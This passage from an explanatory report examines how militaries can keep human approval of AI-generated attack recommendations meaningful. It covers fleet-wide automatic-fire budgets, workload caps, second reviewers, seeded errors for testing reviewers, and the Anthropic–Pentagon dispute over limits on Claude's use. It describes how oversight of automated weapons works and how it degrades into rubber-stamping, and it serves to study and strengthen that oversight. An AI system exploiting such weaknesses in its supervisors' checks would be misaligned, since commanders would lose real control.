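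The danger is much smaller if a force allows automatic fire only at objects about to hit it and leaves retaliation to people. In the example, the Northern ship might still destroy the drone, but a Southern officer would have to choose whether to respond. Phalanx poses less of this risk because its range is too short to attack a distant launcher. Delegating limited authority to fire in advance is therefore easier to justify for protection than for retaliation.

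### Limits for the whole force

Limits on individual platforms can add up to a large total for the whole force. If each of ten ships may fire 12 shots automatically, the fleet may fire 120. Suppose the ships' shared software misclassifies one type of light aircraft as a drone, and 30 of these aircraft leave an island during an evacuation. The ships could shoot down all 30 without any ship exceeding its limit.

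Scharre calls this total the "aggregate damage potential" of all weapons of one type. He argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake, but copies of the same software probably will. A low error rate for each ship can therefore make the fleet seem safer than it is.

With a shared budget, the fleet commander might instead authorise 20 automatic shots in total, give one to each ship and keep ten in reserve. A ship that needed more would ask an officer on the commander's staff to release some of the reserve. In the evacuation, after the first ten shots, somebody would have a chance to examine what had happened. When the reserve was empty, captains would have to approve each shot themselves.

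Jamming could not push the fleet over its budget, because the commander would already have counted the ships' ten shots against it. But a ship under attack by eight drones would use its one shot immediately and then have to wait for seven more, or fire manually. The commander could give each ship more shots at the start, but the fleet could then make more mistakes before anyone looked.

The commander could also limit the number of areas where ships may fire automatically. Ten separate circles with a radius of 10 km cover about 3,140 square kilometres. If the commander activates only the three that face the expected raid, ships can fire automatically in about 940 square kilometres. Allowing only one ship to fire automatically in each area would also prevent several ships from wasting shots on the same drone.

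Neither kind of budget can detect faulty software. The fleet could add a rule that one confirmed mistake suspends automatic fire by every ship with the same software until an officer has reviewed the mistake. But an enemy who staged such a mistake could switch off the automatic defences of all those ships just before an attack.

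## What else could keep a supervisor's approval real?

Limits set in advance reduce the number of attacks that need fresh approval, but someone still has to judge the rest. That person needs enough time, a display that shows uncertainty, and practice at catching mistakes. These measures slow decisions or require more staff, so a military that automated to save time and staff will be tempted to skip them.

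### Capping the number of judgments

A cap on workload addresses the most obvious cause of nominal approval, which is that requests arrive faster than a supervisor can check them. Suppose an officer needs 45 seconds to check each request to attack. If the officer spends at most 45 minutes of each hour on requests, leaving time to follow the wider battle, the cap is 60 requests an hour. A force that produces 120 requests an hour then needs two officers.

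A cap on the number of craft would be easier to enforce but less useful. In the OFFSET trials, confusing situations and faulty networks raised the commanders' workload more than the number of vehicles did. An hourly cap fails if all 60 requests arrive within ten minutes, so it needs to cover a shorter period, such as five requests in any five minutes. The trials did not test any caps, so a military would have to find the right numbers itself.

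When requests exceed the cap, the software can slow down. It holds new requests in order of urgency, drops those that are out of date, and attacks nothing without approval. With one officer and 120 requests an hour, 40 attacks an hour have to wait or never happen. That is acceptable for a raid on a supply depot but not for a ship under missile attack, which needs authority delegated in advance. An enemy could also trigger the slowdown by sending decoys.

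Some designers favour the opposite response, which is to give software more of the work when the operator seems overloaded. Longo wrote his study for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that is developing this kind of "adaptive autonomy" for swarms, using measurements such as brain activity to detect overload. This could help if the software takes over navigation, because the operator would have more time to judge attacks. But if it takes over approvals, nobody will be judging attacks at the busiest moments. Longo warns that such a mode can become the accepted model for how people should work.

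### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer guards against one person's lapse. If the first reviewer misses two wrong recommendations, a second who catches 80% of mistakes would leave an average of 0.4 uncaught, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. On the Vincennes, several people repeated the F-14 label because they had all heard it from one operator. The second reviewer should therefore use different information and not know the first reviewer's answer.

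The second reviewer also has to feel free to object. The captain of USS Sides had good reason to doubt the Vincennes but kept quiet.

At 120 requests an hour, having a second reviewer check every request adds 90 minutes of work per hour. Checking only the riskiest tenth adds nine minutes. But a fishing boat that the software confidently labels as a warship may not look risky, so the second reviewer should also get some requests at random.

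### Showing doubt and alternatives

Reviewers who see only a label and a high confidence score have little reason to question it. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that displays should show uncertainty without overwhelming the user. He suggests measuring how often the software receives data unlike its training data. An officer would learn much more from "95% speedboat, but few wooden boats in training data" than from "95% speedboat".

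The West Point cadets trusted an AI more when it was described as "extensively tested". Labels of this kind affect people, so an inaccurate warning could do harm. Too much detail could also do harm. Matei and Reed cite research which found that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse.

Pfaff would also have staff compare rival explanations, including the null hypothesis that nothing unusual is happening. They would score how well each explanation fits the evidence, giving some evidence more weight. Suppose the software labels a fast boat an attacker. Staff might give an explanation 1 for each fact it accounts for, 0 for each fact it has no bearing on and −1 for each fact it conflicts with, counting speed and heading double.

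| Explanation | Boat is fast (×2) | No answer by radio (×1) | Heading for a village harbour (×2) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack boat | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Smugglers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fishing boat going home | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An officer who saw only "attack boat" might never have thought of smugglers. But the totals don't prove the boat is harmless, and whoever sets the weights influences the result. If the comparison takes two minutes, staff can do it only for doubtful or especially risky targets.

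### Asking for the person's view first

An officer could record "hostile", "civilian" or "unclear" before seeing the software's label, which makes it harder to simply adopt that label. The West Point cadets, who answered first, deferred to the software less than the mosaic wargame players, who saw its plans first. But the tasks were so different that the comparison is only weak evidence that the order matters.

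If an officer gets 120 requests an hour, spending ten seconds recording a view on each takes 20 minutes of that hour, or four minutes if the software requires a view on only one request in five. The officer still knows that the software flagged the boat, so testers should mix in some boats that it did not flag. Recording a view is harder for battle plans, because people in the DASH 3 experiment took about 19 minutes to draft theirs. A commander might instead write down the main danger to avoid, then check whether the software's plan deals with it.

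Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a one-minute form, an officer who refuses 12 requests in an hour loses 12 minutes to forms. A third button could request more information, so an officer in doubt doesn't have to approve or refuse immediately. An "Are you sure?" prompt is a poor substitute for these changes. Longo observes that oversight rules often end up as prompts on a screen, while operators lose the practical ability to interrupt or disagree.

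### Testing whether people catch mistakes

Seeded errors are false recommendations planted by testers. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners notice. Testers can most safely plant false attack recommendations in a training system or among targets for a later day. In live use, the software would have to block the weapon and reveal the planted error as soon as the officer answered, and the block might fail.

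If 2% of requests contain planted errors, they take up about 2% of the reviewers' time and give reviewers a reason to keep looking when real mistakes are rare. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many errors an officer catches. An officer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If the officer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

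Practice without the software addresses the gradual loss of skill. A crew that identified boats by hand in one shift out of twenty would give up 5% of its software-assisted time. Such practice might also help people resist wrong advice, but the West Point study did not test that.

Trials at wartime volume would show how many requests staff can check before they start missing more errors. Testers could send the same staff 60, 120 and then 240 requests an hour, plant errors throughout, and note where the detection rate drops. That would be a much better basis for a workload cap than an assumed 45 seconds. An exercise with 50 targets a day reveals little about how well staff would check targets when their software can reportedly process 5,000. Such trials need many people and can't reproduce the fear of real combat, although testers can include fatigue by running them at the end of a long shift.

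### Judging plans that have no answer key

Seeded errors work only when testers know the right answer. Testers can plant a fishing boat labelled as a warship, or a plan that uses infrared weapons in cloud, but nobody can say in advance whether a workable plan will succeed. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may rest on a spurious pattern, so past results are a weak reason to trust the next plan. Relying on an experienced officer's feel for a plan is no safer, because it can reinforce the officer's biases.

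He proposes asking how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits the conditions in which it has to work:

- **Representational fit** means that the system describes the battlefield accurately, in useful detail, and picks out real anomalies without too many false alarms.
- **Inferential fit** means that its explanations account for the evidence, agree with what the staff already know, and reduce uncertainty enough for the commander to act.
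- **Output and adaptive fit** means that it leads to good decisions and improves as results come in.

Staff would score these measures in every planning cycle and watch the trend. If false alarms rose for several days after the enemy changed its camouflage, a commander would have a concrete reason to check recommendations more carefully. Pfaff also wants designers to identify in advance the points where a person has to intervene.

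The framework helps address a real gap, but Pfaff proposes it without reporting a trial. The scoring would take staff time, and some measures depend on the commander's own tolerance for risk. His use of "cognitive resonance" is more worrying. He takes the term from Putnoki and Orosz, who define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score near 1 could mean that the software confirms whatever the commander already believes. Approvals would then be quick and refusals rare, which is also what happens when nobody checks the recommendations.

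### Logs, reviews and simpler forces

A useful log records how long each review took, what the officer opened, how many requests were waiting and who set the pace. Without the number of waiting requests and who set the pace, investigators may blame the officer for a workload that someone else created. Pfaff cites Peters and colleagues' warning that measures of decision quality are of little use without the reasons behind a decision, so the log should include a short reason for at least a sample of approvals and refusals. Longo notes that people work with later reviews in mind. If the rules require each review to last 45 seconds, some officers will just leave the screen open that long.

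Independent reviewers can check whether the decisions were sound. If software produces 5,000 targets a day and supervisors approve them all, checking a random 5% for ten minutes each would take only about 42 hours of work a day, enough for five or six people. The reviewers need their own sources of information, or they will repeat the errors in the original file. Reviews done after an attack can stop the same mistake from happening again, though they can't save anyone already killed.

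Pfaff describes a dilemma about blame. Commanders who are held responsible for what they should have known may avoid software they can't fully understand, but if they are held responsible only for what they could have known, people can use opaque software to excuse their own failures. Part of the answer may be to judge commanders on what they clearly control, such as staffing and the pace of requests.

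Force design can reduce coordination work. Fixed teams of one sensor, one decoy and one launcher would cut the sixty craft's 400 possible sensor-launcher pairs to 20, but a launcher would become useless if its sensor sank. As a compromise, commanders could let craft share within groups of five teams, which would allow 100 pairs. Having fewer pairs makes coordination easier, but it doesn't reduce the number of doubtful boats that somebody has to judge.

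### Limits set by suppliers

Suppliers may know their software's weaknesses better than the officers who use it, and they can refuse to sell it for some purposes. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to do this with the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's court petition as saying that the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* summarises Anthropic's position that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons.

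The Pentagon treated the restrictions as a danger to its operations. On 3 March 2026, Hegseth formally found that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth used two laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), and the company challenged his use of them in separate courts.

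The results differed. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and called the government's record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which did not suggest that it genuinely feared sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

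In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's intentions but held that this law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

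A supplier's limits are fairly weak protection because the customer can go elsewhere. By June 2026 the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, its chief technology officer said (MeriTalk, 2026). Like the UN experts' definition, a ban on fully autonomous weapons also doesn't obviously cover nominal approval. A military has good reason to worry about software that might not perform a task during a war. Contracts that required detailed logs, published error rates and a limit on the pace of requests would do more to prevent nominal approval, while leaving the choice of missions to the government.

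### Signs that approval has become nominal

Four measurements could give an early warning, although each can mislead:

| Sign | What it may mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time falls as requests increase | People are shortening their checks to keep up | A surge may contain easier cases, and an open screen does not prove that anyone is looking at it |
| The refusal rate falls | Reviewers have stopped looking for mistakes | Better software also lowers it, and a quota would encourage pointless refusals |
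| Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors | They would miss real errors too | Planted errors may be too obvious, or unlike the real ones |
| More approvals come without anyone opening the evidence | Officers are relying on the label | Some people may open files only to satisfy the log |

A median review time can hide very short reviews. If an officer spends 50 seconds on each of six requests and two seconds on each of four others, the median is 50 seconds. Militaries should therefore also report the share of reviews that were too short to be real checks.

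Review time and the share of seeded errors caught are more useful together. Suppose the median review time falls from 45 seconds to 15. If reviewers still catch 80% of seeded errors, they may have become more skilled or have a better display. If they catch only 40%, approval has probably become nominal for many targets. Someone besides the commander who set the pace should also see those figures, because the obvious remedies are fewer requests or more staff.
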